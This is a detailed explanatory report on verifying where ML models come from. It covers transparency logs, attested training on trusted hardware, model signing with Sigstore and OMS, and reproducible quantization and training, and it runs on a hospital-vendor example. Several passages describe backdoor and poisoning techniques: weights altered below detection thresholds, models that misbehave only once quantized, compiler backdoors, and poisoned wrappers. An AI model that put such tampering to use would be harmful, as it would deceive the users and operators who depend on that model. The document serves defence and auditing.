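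A developer can make its training records harder to forge later by putting the hash of each record in a transparency log, a public append-only list, on the day it makes the record. It would then have to plan any deception during training, because records rewritten for an audit a year later wouldn't match the logged hashes.

Smaller companies can have the same problem even when it isn't obvious. GitHub Actions, for example, can start a job on the customer's own server. If that server also generates the provenance, SLSA's requirements apply to that server, and GitHub's security is irrelevant. An assessor who sees a well-known service in the record should ask whose machines ran the training.

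### Hardware that signs what ran

Protected hardware can reduce the need to trust administrators. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or change, even if an intruder controls the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware encrypts memory, detects tampering with it, and signs a hash of the software loaded at startup. The signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, so the assessor trusts Intel or NVIDIA instead of the server's operator.

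For the vendor's fine-tuning run, this could work as follows:

1. The cloud provider starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor hashes the software as it loads.
2. The GPU starts in its own protected mode and signs a report on its configuration. The hardware encrypts the connection between GPU and processor.
3. A program in the virtual machine hashes the script, the base model and the reports, runs the training and hashes the new weights.
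4. The processor signs a statement, called a quote, that contains those hashes and the hash of the software it loaded.
5. The hospital verifies the signatures with the manufacturers' certificates and compares the software's hash with a known good value.

The processor measures only the software. The hashes of the data and the weights come from the program in step 3, so somebody has to review that program and publish the hash of the reviewed version.

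An administrator who can log in to the protected virtual machine is still a danger. *EnclaveX* (2026) addresses this with a component that measures each machine-learning program as it runs, and a separate service that releases secrets only to programs that match a policy. The partner clinics could encrypt their reports and use a similar system to release the key only to the approved training program. If the vendor altered the program, the program couldn't decrypt the reports.

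SLSA has begun to grade such protections in its *Build Environment track*, a working draft that may still change or be dropped. The highest level requires trusted hardware to attest the environment in which a build runs. Users must still trust the platform's control plane, which verifies the hardware's attestations and supplies the job's inputs. The draft's section on builds that run on many machines contains only the word "TODO", so the track doesn't yet help with the largest training runs.

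### Prototypes and their cost

In 2024, a research system called Laminator ran training inside a protected area of an Intel processor and attested the data, the model and the process. According to *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), this worked efficiently for classifiers but doesn't scale to large language models, because all the computation must stay in that area. Language models need GPUs and datasets too large for protected memory. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) aims to cover whole pipelines by combining trusted hardware with transparency logs.

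Chantasantitam and colleagues built their own system on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both in protected mode. It can attest fine-tuning, quantization and evaluation, among other operations, and they report less than 11% overhead for common ones. They say they aimed for low overhead compared with confidential computing in the same environment, so the figure probably excludes the overhead of protected mode itself. An extra 11% would add about three minutes to the vendor's run and more than six days to a 60-day run. The overhead could also be quite different on a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

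A large dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where an attacker could change a report after somebody hashed the dataset but before the training program read it. The manifest wouldn't reveal that change, so the system also hashes each record when the program uses it. Training reads records in random order, so the system combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on order. A simplified version would add the hashes together as numbers. If the program read all 30,000 reports three times, the total should be three times the sum for the dataset, and one altered report would change that total.

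Older GPUs have no protected mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model and the checking program in a protected area of the main processor and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The protected program repeats a random part of the GPU's work and compares the results. For example, if it rechecked 1% of the steps, it would have about a 63% chance of catching someone who falsified 100 steps, but a 1% chance of catching someone who falsified only one. The paper uses this design for differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one record.

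A laboratory that won't publish its code could still use hardware attestation to give an auditor evidence of how it trained a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests sharing logs of the workload with auditors, who would check them manually. In this approach, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the initial software and a session key. The session key then signs the code and data that the system loads later. The software can provide evidence of how the hardware was used, but it can't prevent other uses. The laboratory could train a second, unrecorded model on the same machines, so the auditor has to compare hashes to check that the released weights came from the attested run.

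### How attackers break protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from protected hardware. Some inferred a key from side channels, such as tiny differences in timing or memory use, and others attached a device to the connection between the processor and its memory. Anyone with the key that signs quotes can produce a valid-looking quote for a program that never ran.

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side-channel and physical attacks from the threats their system defends against. SLSA's draft accepts the same risks even at its highest level.

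Physical access matters most for the laboratory with its own cluster, because a laboratory that wanted to forge a record would have direct access to the machines. A vendor that rents machines from a large cloud provider can't easily attach anything to them, so the same hardware gives the hospital better evidence about the vendor than about the laboratory. The assessor should ask where the machines are, who can open them and whether their firmware has the latest security fixes.

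### A gate that acts on the evidence

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automated gate that would check such evidence before a model enters any trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate would check the file format, verify signatures and provenance, and scan for malicious code, then allow, block or quarantine the model.

Producers would supply two sets of signed claims, each tied to the model's hash. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run logs. Release claims cover matters such as the file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions the model needs.

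The gate's designers don't expect signed provenance to be available everywhere, so the gate doesn't reject every model that lacks it. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint from a public hub with no signing identity and in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the file and lists possible fixes, such as a safer format or the missing signature. If the organization has a tool that opens files in isolation and the file behaves suspiciously there, the gate can block it.

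This four-page position paper has no test results. It describes a plan to test the gate on a compromised package, a collection of malicious model files and some backdoored models, and to count how many steps of an attack trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score very well, so the plan to measure false alarms on clean models is just as important. Quarantine also takes staff time, and a team that gets 50 alerts a week will soon start approving exceptions.

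### An individual proposal for a full chain

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for linked records from the training data to the model's answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is dated March 31, 2026 and is set to expire on October 2. Sharif labeled it as intended for the standards track, but an individual can submit such a draft without the IETF's endorsement, so a buyer shouldn't accept a claim that a product using the format "follows the IETF standard".

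In the draft, a producer signs a record of the dataset, then a record of the weights that contains the hash of the dataset record. Records for quantization and deployment are linked in the same way, and the deployed system then signs each answer. A verifier can trace an answer back to the data.

The dataset record uses a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing every document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. A clinic could use about 15 hashes to confirm that a particular report was among the vendor's 30,000, without seeing anyone else's reports.

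The chain is weakest at training. The weights record identifies a training run, but the draft's example has no fields for the script or its settings, and the chain has no separate link for a base model. The hospital's vendor would have no obvious place to record any of these. A producer could also sign genuine weights together with the record of a dataset it never used. SLSA provenance or a hardware quote would be better evidence of how the weights were trained.

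Signed answers could help customers of closed models, because each reply would include the hash of the deployed weights and customers would notice when it changed. But if the provider controls the signing key, it can keep sending the old hash after replacing the model. The draft includes a hardware attestation in the deployment record, which would address this only if the hardware also kept the signing key from the provider and used it to sign only the attested model's answers.

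### An accurate record of bad training

Suppose the contractor's labeler marked the implant reports as routine before the vendor hashed the dataset. The platform loads that dataset, runs the reviewed script on the right base model and signs an accurate record. Every value matches what the hospital expects, because the vendor gave the hospital the hash of the falsely labeled dataset. Protected hardware would sign the same hashes. Malicious code that two engineers had approved would also pass. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone can't rule out a backdoor.

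Once somebody discovers the false labels, the vendor can search its provenance records for the dataset's hash, find every model it trained on those reports and tell each customer which file to stop using. Without those records, it would have to guess which models were affected or withdraw everything it had released since the labeler started work.

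## Is this the file the developer released?

The vendor's training and conversion records identify the model by its hash. The hospital still has to check that the files on its own server are the ones the vendor released, because someone could have changed them on the download server or in transit. The settings and the template need this check as much as the weights do.

Developers can sign all of these files together with OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. Version 1.0 of the signing library from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer had come out less than three months earlier. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature file that can cover a model of any size and format.

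### Signing the bundle

The vendor signs its release in four steps:

1. It hashes every file in the bundle.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the data needed to check them in a separate file, usually called `model.sig`, and publishes that file with the model.

The manifest for the hospital's model might contain these entries, with invented names and shortened hashes:

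| Path | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| `weights-4bit.gguf` | `9f2c...` |
| `settings.json` | `41d7...` |
| `template.txt` | `c80a...` |
| `postprocess.py` | `7be3...` |

The vendor could instead sign each file separately, but then an intruder could pair January's template with May's weights. Every signature would be valid, although the vendor never released that combination. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns against per-file signatures for this reason. With a manifest, the check fails because the old template's hash doesn't match the one listed.

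*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI, advises developers to sign models as early as possible. If a developer signs only on release day, an insider could have changed the weights at any time since training ended. The developer should therefore sign the fine-tuned weights when training finishes, then sign the complete bundle when publishing it.

### Checking the bundle

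The hospital begins with the signer. Under CoSAI's procedure, the hospital first decides whether it accepts this signer for this model, then verifies the signature on the manifest. Next it hashes the files on its own disk and compares each hash with the manifest. With the OpenSSF tool, one command does all of this:

```
model_signing verify sigstore radiology-triage-2.1 \
  --signature model.sig \
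  --identity releases@vendor.example \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

Red Hat tried the procedure on a small model from IBM's Granite family. The check succeeded on the original folder but failed with the error "Signature mismatch" after the tester deleted one configuration file. The message didn't name the missing file, so an assessor may have to go through the manifest to find out what changed.

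A check can't detect changes made to a file afterward. CoSAI recommends verifying the file right after the download and, ideally, again just before the computer loads the model into memory. The hospital should also make the folder read-only, because another program on the same server could otherwise change the files after the check but before the model loads.

### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore

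The simplest way to sign is with a key pair that the vendor creates once and uses for years. The hospital needs the public key from a source that an intruder on the download server can't change, such as the contract. If a thief copies the secret key, the vendor has to tell every customer to stop accepting signatures made with it. Customers then can't rely on the signature alone to verify older releases either, because the thief can put any date on a signature.

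With a certificate chain, the hospital doesn't need to know each key in advance. A certificate authority, an organization that checks identities, signs a statement that a particular key belongs to the vendor. The hospital trusts the authority and accepts any key the authority has certified for that vendor. The authority can revoke the certificate if the key is stolen, but this helps only customers whose software checks for revocations.

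Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, or an automated training job identifies itself in a similar way. The signing program creates a temporary key, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to that identity. The program signs the manifest and discards the key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for every training pipeline.

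The certificate expires long before most customers check it. Suppose it was valid from 09:00 to 09:10 on May 4, and Sigstore's public log recorded the signature at 09:02. If the hospital checks in August, it can still see from the log that the vendor signed while the certificate was valid.

| | Long-lived key | Certificate chain | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital must know first | The vendor's public key | The authority's root certificate and the vendor's name | The signer's account and login provider |
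| What a thief needs | The secret key | The secret key | Access to the account or the release system |
| When the theft stops being useful | When every customer drops the key | When the certificate expires or customers learn of its revocation | When the vendor regains control |
| Public record of each signature | None by default | None by default | An entry in the log |

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) works with keys, certificates and Sigstore. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) recommends keys or certificates for servers without internet access, because checking a Sigstore signature requires a connection to public services. A laboratory may also not want a public log to reveal when it signs unreleased models. It can run a private Sigstore service instead, but then outsiders can't monitor the log.

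### A log with four entries

A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, as Sharif's draft does with the documents in a dataset. The single value at the top is called the root. With four entries, A to D, the tree looks like this, where H means "the hash of":

```
                 root = H(hAB, hCD)
                /                  \
      hAB = H(hA, hB)        hCD = H(hC, hD)
        /        \             /        \
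      hA          hB         hC          hD
```

The log's operator signs the root. Suppose entry C is the vendor's signature on the hospital's model. To show that C is in the log, the vendor includes the hashes hD and hAB in `model.sig`. The hospital's program computes hC from the entry, combines it with hD to get hCD, and then combines hAB with hCD. If the result equals the root that the operator signed, the log contains C. The program doesn't need the other entries, and for a log of a billion entries it would need only about 30 hashes.

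If the operator later replaces entry B, hB changes, which changes hAB and then the root. Anyone who saved the earlier root can see that it no longer matches, provided the log still has four entries.

The log has usually grown since the watcher saved the old root. If entries E and F have been added, the new root should be the hash of the old root combined with hEF. The watcher checks this by asking the operator for hEF and computing the hash. If the operator has changed B, the first half of the new tree has a different hash, and the operator can't find a value for hEF that makes the result match the new root unless it can break the hash function. The watcher then has two inconsistent roots, both signed by the operator, which is good evidence of tampering.

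A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, showing one to the hospital and the other to the vendor. Each log would look consistent to whoever checked it. The hospital and the vendor could detect this only by comparing roots or relying on independent organizations, called witnesses, that check and countersign each new root.

### Somebody has to watch the log

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a signature, but not that the vendor approved it. If a thief gets into the vendor's account and signs a poisoned model, the log records the signature and the hospital's check succeeds. The theft does leave a public entry under the vendor's name. If the vendor released two models in May and the log has three entries for that month, the vendor should investigate the extra one.

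A rogue insider can still release a model signed as the company, but monitoring the log gives the company a chance to find out. Sigstore overstates this protection when it claims that monitoring means an insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company". The signing library's PyPI page, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity and mentions that an automated monitor is in development.

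The monitor also has to be fast. LiteLLM's malicious October release was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a weekly log check would have come too late for everyone who installed it. An assessor can ask the vendor who receives the alerts and how quickly they respond. The vendor's management can test the answer by signing a harmless file without warning the person on duty.

The hospital must also require a log entry. If its software accepts a plain signature from an old key, a thief who has that key can sign a file without leaving any public record.

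### What the check costs

A computer has to read every byte of a model to verify it. The hospital's model has 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each and takes up 4 or 5 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in well under a minute. Larger models take long enough that it matters when the check is run.

Kliukovkin measured this while working on KServe, an open-source platform for running models on groups of servers. The largest test file was 140 gigabytes, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

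| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the largest file afterwards added almost 20 minutes, because the server had to read all of it from disk again. The disk in this test was fairly slow, so the delay would be shorter on many servers. The figures leave out the signature check, which may need a few network requests but doesn't take longer for a larger model.

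An operator who wants to repeat the check each time a model loads has to hash the model again after the download. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved this hashing to the GPU. On an ordinary processor, it took up to 26 seconds for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. One of the reasons for their work was a case at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where an intern sabotaged the company's internal models.

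Gan and Ghodsi report that their system, Sentry, was up to 269 times faster with SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors compute slowly. With the more common SHA-256, the same GPU was at most about 30 times faster. They tested only NVIDIA hardware and no model larger than 1.6 billion parameters. Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory, so the template and settings would still need a separate check.

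Estimates for bigger models vary a lot. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) says that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to check 100 gigabytes. It also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which works out to only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Operators are better off timing the check on their own machines.

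### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every one of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to a CoSAI paper that had an NVIDIA employee among its editors. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the signing project, says that Google's hub Kaggle is "actively adopting" OMS, which could mean anything from planning to use it to checking every upload.

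On Hugging Face, a developer can upload `model.sig` with the model's other files, and users can verify the model on their own computers. Hugging Face also marks revisions that a developer has signed with a GPG key, an older kind of long-lived key, but this is separate from OMS. Sigstore has proposed that hubs verify OMS signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page. That would be convenient, but a user who relies on the hub's label has to trust the hub again.

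Even a complete count of signed models wouldn't show how many users are protected, because users verify signatures on their own machines, usually without leaving a public record. In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that checking signatures when downloading models still took manual work, even though producers had begun to sign them.

Some tools can automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces one for Kubernetes, the system many companies use to run programs across their servers. Kliukovkin points out that it checks only the programs an administrator has labeled and doesn't check KServe's own downloads. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the part of KServe that downloads models, but the project was still reviewing the design in July.

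In the strict mode of that design, the model doesn't start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashes. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. But strict mode also lets that attacker stop the service by damaging one file. An outage could delay the hospital's urgent reports, so the hospital should keep the last verified version ready on a separate server. The design also has a mode that only warns, which Kliukovkin says should not count as a security control.

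### How a valid signature can mislead

Anyone can sign a model, so users need to get the expected signer's identity from somewhere the uploader doesn't control. IBM, for example, names its signing account on its own website. The repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have included a valid signature from whoever uploaded it, and the check would have succeeded for a user who copied the expected identity from the repository's page. Users should also specify the login provider, because a careless or dishonest provider could confirm that a signer owns somebody else's email address.

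A thief with the vendor's secret key or account can sign as the vendor. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result. They didn't need the signing key, though CoSAI mentions the attack as a case where one leaked. LiteLLM's release system also signed its attacker's code in October. Short-lived certificates wouldn't have prevented either attack, since the genuine release system would have requested the certificate.

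A valid signature can also belong to an outdated model. Suppose the vendor's March model missed some fractures and the May version fixed this. An intruder on the download server could put the March bundle back, with its original `model.sig`, and every hash would match. Kliukovkin recommends checking the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version, but doesn't say how a system should establish that a version is recent enough. The hospital could record the newest version it has accepted and require a person to approve anything older. It can't ban older versions, because it may need to go back to one if an update fails.

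Verification can miss files that the manifest doesn't list. The verification command IBM publishes skips the folder where git keeps its history, which is reasonable because that folder isn't part of the model. But Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the tool ignore every file missing from the manifest. Some loading programs use a separate template file, if there is one, instead of the template in the settings. An intruder who added such a file could change what the model receives without altering anything the vendor signed. The hospital should leave this option off and treat an unexpected file as a failure.

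### Clean weights inside an altered application

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August 2026, shows why the manifest has to cover more than the weights. The researchers left the weights unchanged but modified the wrapper (the code that prepares the model's input and processes its answer) and the settings the wrapper reads. Neither change had to look suspicious by itself, but together they altered the answer after the model had produced it.

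The attack worked on fifteen language and vision-language models, including closed ones. A company that uses a closed model over the internet often runs its own wrapper, which the provider's security doesn't protect. A signature on the weights would have stayed valid in every case. Scanning one file at a time can also miss the attack, because the behavior depends on two files together.

The demonstration works only if a secret value is on the machine that runs the application, and an attacker who can only upload files would have to find another way to put it there. But an attacker could get past a signature that covers only the weights more simply, by changing a single line in an unsigned wrapper so that some of the model's "urgent" answers become "routine".

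Signing the whole bundle protects against an outsider who alters the wrapper, but not against a malicious vendor, who can alter the wrapper and then sign the bundle. Someone would have to read the wrapper to find the change, which is possible because the wrapper is ordinary code.

The hospital's own technicians may also have written part of the wrapper, such as the script that puts a red flag on a doctor's worklist. The vendor's manifest can't cover a file that the vendor never had, so the hospital should make a second manifest for the complete application, sign it after testing, and check it whenever the application starts.

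### The case for signing, and a reply

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that open models need signatures because attackers can replace a model with malware, and some have already exploited weaknesses in the model supply chain. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, add that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. With signatures, a user can download a model from any hub or mirror and still check that it came from the developer.

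The usual objection to signing is that a signature shows who published a model but not whether the model is sound. Liu and Tsai raise a similar objection to signed conversions. Users may also take a "verified" label to mean that somebody tested the model.

The reply is correct, but it is a reason to do other checks as well, not to skip signing. Without a signature, the hospital couldn't be sure that its test results or the vendor's training records applied to the file it received. Supporters sometimes overstate what signing does. CoSAI says that it "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. If users check signatures, a hub can't alter a signed model without detection, but it can still offer an old version or remove the signature, which works if nobody asks for it.

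Attestations can also cover test scores, as CoSAI describes. The vendor could sign a statement that the model found 96% of urgent reports in a trial. The hospital would still have only the vendor's word for the number, but if it were false, the vendor could not easily deny having made the claim about that exact file.

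## Can an outsider recompute the model and get the same file?

The hospital can check that its bundle came from the vendor, but it still relies on the vendor's records to know how the vendor produced the weights. If a step gives the same output every time, an outsider can check it without relying on those records by repeating the step from its stated inputs and comparing hashes. Software developers call this a reproducible build.

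### Reproducible builds in ordinary software

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. Many programs used to fail this test for trivial reasons, such as the build writing the current date into the program or adding files in whatever order the disk listed them. Developers fixed these problems one at a time, and where they couldn't, they recorded the build environment so that others could recreate it. Liu and Tsai report that after about ten years of this work, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, come out identical in the project's tests.

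If a rebuild matches, the assessor no longer has to trust the producer or its build platform for that step. The company's own signature didn't expose the SolarWinds attack, but if the build had been reproducible, an auditor with access to the source could have rebuilt the program on a clean machine and seen that the hashes differed.

Rebuilding can miss a backdoor that the build tools insert. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson imagined a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, with two hidden additions. The first added a secret password to the login program when the compiler built it. The second put both additions back when the compiler built a new version of itself from clean source. Reading the source would not reveal the backdoor, and everyone who rebuilt the login program with that compiler would get the same bytes and the same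 backdoor.

Rebuilders can protect themselves by using tools with different origins. If two firms convert a model's weights with the same downloaded program, a backdoor in that program will fool both. They would learn more if each compiled the program from source with a different compiler. That wouldn't expose harmful code in the source itself, which somebody would have to find by reading it.

SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds at any level and relies instead on a few trusted build platforms. Its FAQ gives several reasons. Rebuilds don't protect against bad source code or a compromised download site, and one attack can compromise all rebuilders that run the same software. Some builds are also hard to make reproducible, and a company with closed source code would have to show it to several outsiders or run several independent build systems itself. SLSA still accepts independent rebuilds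 as one way to meet its requirements, though.

### Could anyone repeat the quantization?

Quantization should be one of the easier steps to repeat, since it needs no training data and often runs on an ordinary processor. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to examine whether outsiders could repeat this step. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. Two repositories had no weight file, which left 198.

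To repeat a quantization, an outsider needs the full-precision weights and the calibration file, if the publisher used one. This file holds measurements of which weights matter most. The outsider also needs to know which version of the quantizing program the publisher used and how it was compiled.

| What an outsider could find | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| The full-precision weights and any calibration file | 148 |
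| The version of the quantizing program, on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting behind that program | 0 |

The figure of 148 is generous because it counts a fine-tuned model if the weights of its parent are public. Only 111 repositories pass if each must supply its own full-precision file.

The study's main result is that none of the 198 repositories disclosed everything. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a file's own metadata couldn't pass that part of the test. The files may still be reproducible, because an outsider can guess the environment and confirm the guess with a matching hash. Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 this way, and the number that can be reproduced could be much higher.

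### Seven files out of eight

Liu and Tsai tested four repositories more closely, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. The models were versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. They tried to recreate two files for each model, one at roughly 4 bits per weight and one at 8. They matched one of the eight files using only what the model cards disclosed.

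The researchers then supplied two settings that the cards had left out. One was the list of model parts kept at higher precision. A "4-bit" file usually has some of these, and this publisher often used its own selection, which anyone can read from the finished file. All 23 of the publisher's quantized versions of the smallest model matched once the researchers had this list, whereas none had matched using the card alone.

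The other setting was floating-point contraction. To calculate *a × b + c*, a processor can do both steps in one operation and round once, or it can multiply, round, add and round again. The results sometimes differ in the last digit. The quantizer can then compute a slightly different scale for a group of weights, which changes the numbers it stores for them.

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on x86 processors, which most servers use, and five matched on arm64, which current Apple computers use. The file that failed on both came from an older release of the program, which adapts itself to the machine that compiles it. The other two failures on arm64 were harmless because the files encoded some zeros differently without changing their values.

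Compiling the program with contraction off removes most of the difference between processors. In another test, of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, default builds on the two processor types gave different files in three of four formats, but all four matched with contraction off. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.06% higher with contraction off, a change too small to distinguish from chance. That quality measurement covers only one model and one format. llama.cpp doesn't turn contraction off by default, and a proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

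Liu and Tsai regenerated the calibration file from the same text with the stated version of the program. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the original, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Quantizing with the regenerated file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. An outsider therefore needs the original calibration file, with a hash to identify it.

The hospital's vendor could record all these settings in a few lines. It may be less willing to hand over the full-precision weights, which are probably its most valuable asset. It could instead give them to a firm both sides trust, which would report only whether the result matched. The firm should compare the weights separately from the rest of the file, because llama.cpp writes the local path of the calibration file into the metadata. That path will differ on the firm's computer and change the hash of the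 whole file.

Most people who download a model will never recompute it themselves. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of all the inputs, and that independent rebuilders should publish their results in a transparency log. Users could then look up whether anyone got a different file.

### Why a near match isn't enough

If the firm can't recreate the vendor's environment, the hashes will differ even when the vendor is honest. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering the firm would allow if it instead accepted a file that was almost the same.

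Differences not caused by tampering were small. Changing the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit model, mostly by tiny amounts. Moving a 4-bit weight to the next possible value changed it about 20 times as much. A statistical test could therefore detect random tampering once it affected 0.02% of the weights if the verifier knew which two environments to compare, or about 0.2% if the verifier had to allow for several. In the latter case, about two million altered weights could go undetected in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

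A careful attacker needs far fewer. The researchers changed the numbers that represent a single word in the model's vocabulary, in steps too small for the test to detect. The altered model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An assessor worried about deliberate tampering should therefore insist on an exact match.

Recomputing a random part of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker altered 100 of the 27 million groups of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, a verifier would have to recompute around 800,000 groups to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

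Even an exact match verifies only the quantization step. Attackers can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them, so the hospital should run its tests on the quantized file. Recomputing the model would not reveal a harmful calibration file either. Liu and Tsai tested quantization only on CPUs and warn that methods designed for GPUs may not give repeatable results.

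### Why two honest training runs differ

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after most operations. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

In the first line, 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, so both small numbers are lost. In the second, the computer adds the small numbers to each other first, so they still affect the total.

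Training consists largely of long sums like this, and a GPU splits each one among thousands of small processors. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work, and sometimes which processor finishes first. A difference in the last digit slightly changes the weights that the next training step starts from.

Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertiSum* that splitting a model with 8 billion parameters across four GPUs instead of two changed some of its predicted words, even before any training. These changes were 18 times as common with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Developers increasingly train with such short numbers because they are faster, so the problem may get worse.

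A deterministic run gives the same result every time on one machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reserves "reproducible" for a run that also gives the same result on different hardware. Most machine-learning libraries offer a deterministic mode, which *DASH* (2026) describes as increasingly standard in industry, although it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A developer with such a system can repeat its own run, but an outsider needs either the same hardware in the same arrangement or a method that gives the same result on different hardware.

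### Checks that allow a margin

Researchers first tried to tolerate these differences. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that the developer save the weights at intervals, along with the training settings and signatures of the data used in each interval. A verifier picks some intervals, starting with those where the weights changed most, and repeats the training for each. The check succeeds if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

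The largest model tested was an image classifier with about 23 million parameters. Most of the overhead comes from storing the saves and repeating part of the run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each save would take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, plus the data needed to resume training from that point.

The check's margin for honest differences let someone who had stolen a finished model invent a training history for it, as long as each fake step landed close enough to the next save. Another group soon showed how to do this by making small changes to the training data, using less computation than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then presented attacks that needed even less computation and worked against more versions of the check. The paper, written partly by members of the original team, concluded that nobody could prove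 such a method secure without a better theory of how training works.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check what data a model was trained on. For a short time after training on an example, a model predicts it slightly better than similar examples it hasn't reached yet. If the developer hands over the weights saved during training and the order of the data, a verifier can look for this effect at each save. This only requires running the model on samples, which takes much less computation than training it again. The researchers tested the method on models including the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, which has roughly 120 million parameters. They detected the attacks then known against proof-of-learning.

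This check can expose a developer who used a substantially different dataset. Donaghy and colleagues point out that it is much weaker against a backdoor, because an attacker may need to add only a few documents. A check based on samples could easily miss the 250 documents that were enough in the poisoning experiments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that tests of a finished model can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a particular record was in the training data.

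### Runs that another machine can replay exactly

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the margin. The developer trains with more digits than it needs and rounds the intermediate results. If one GPU calculates 2.4831 and another 2.4829, both round to 2.48. But 2.4849 rounds down and 2.4851 rounds up, so the developer also records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor follows that record.

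An "optimistic" method for checking training has produced exact copies of training runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models up to the smallest GPT-2. It is called optimistic because everyone accepts the developer's result unless an auditor gets a different one. The auditor has to repeat the training, so the check takes about as much computing as the original run.

By 2026, researchers could replay parts of much larger runs. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps exactly, on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and never combines multiplication and addition into one operation. The team published the training data, a hash for every step and the model's full state every 100 steps.

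Training Open-1B took about a month on 48 GPUs, roughly five times as long as it would have with ordinary software. Partly because training was so slow, the team used only a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores lower than that model on standard tests.

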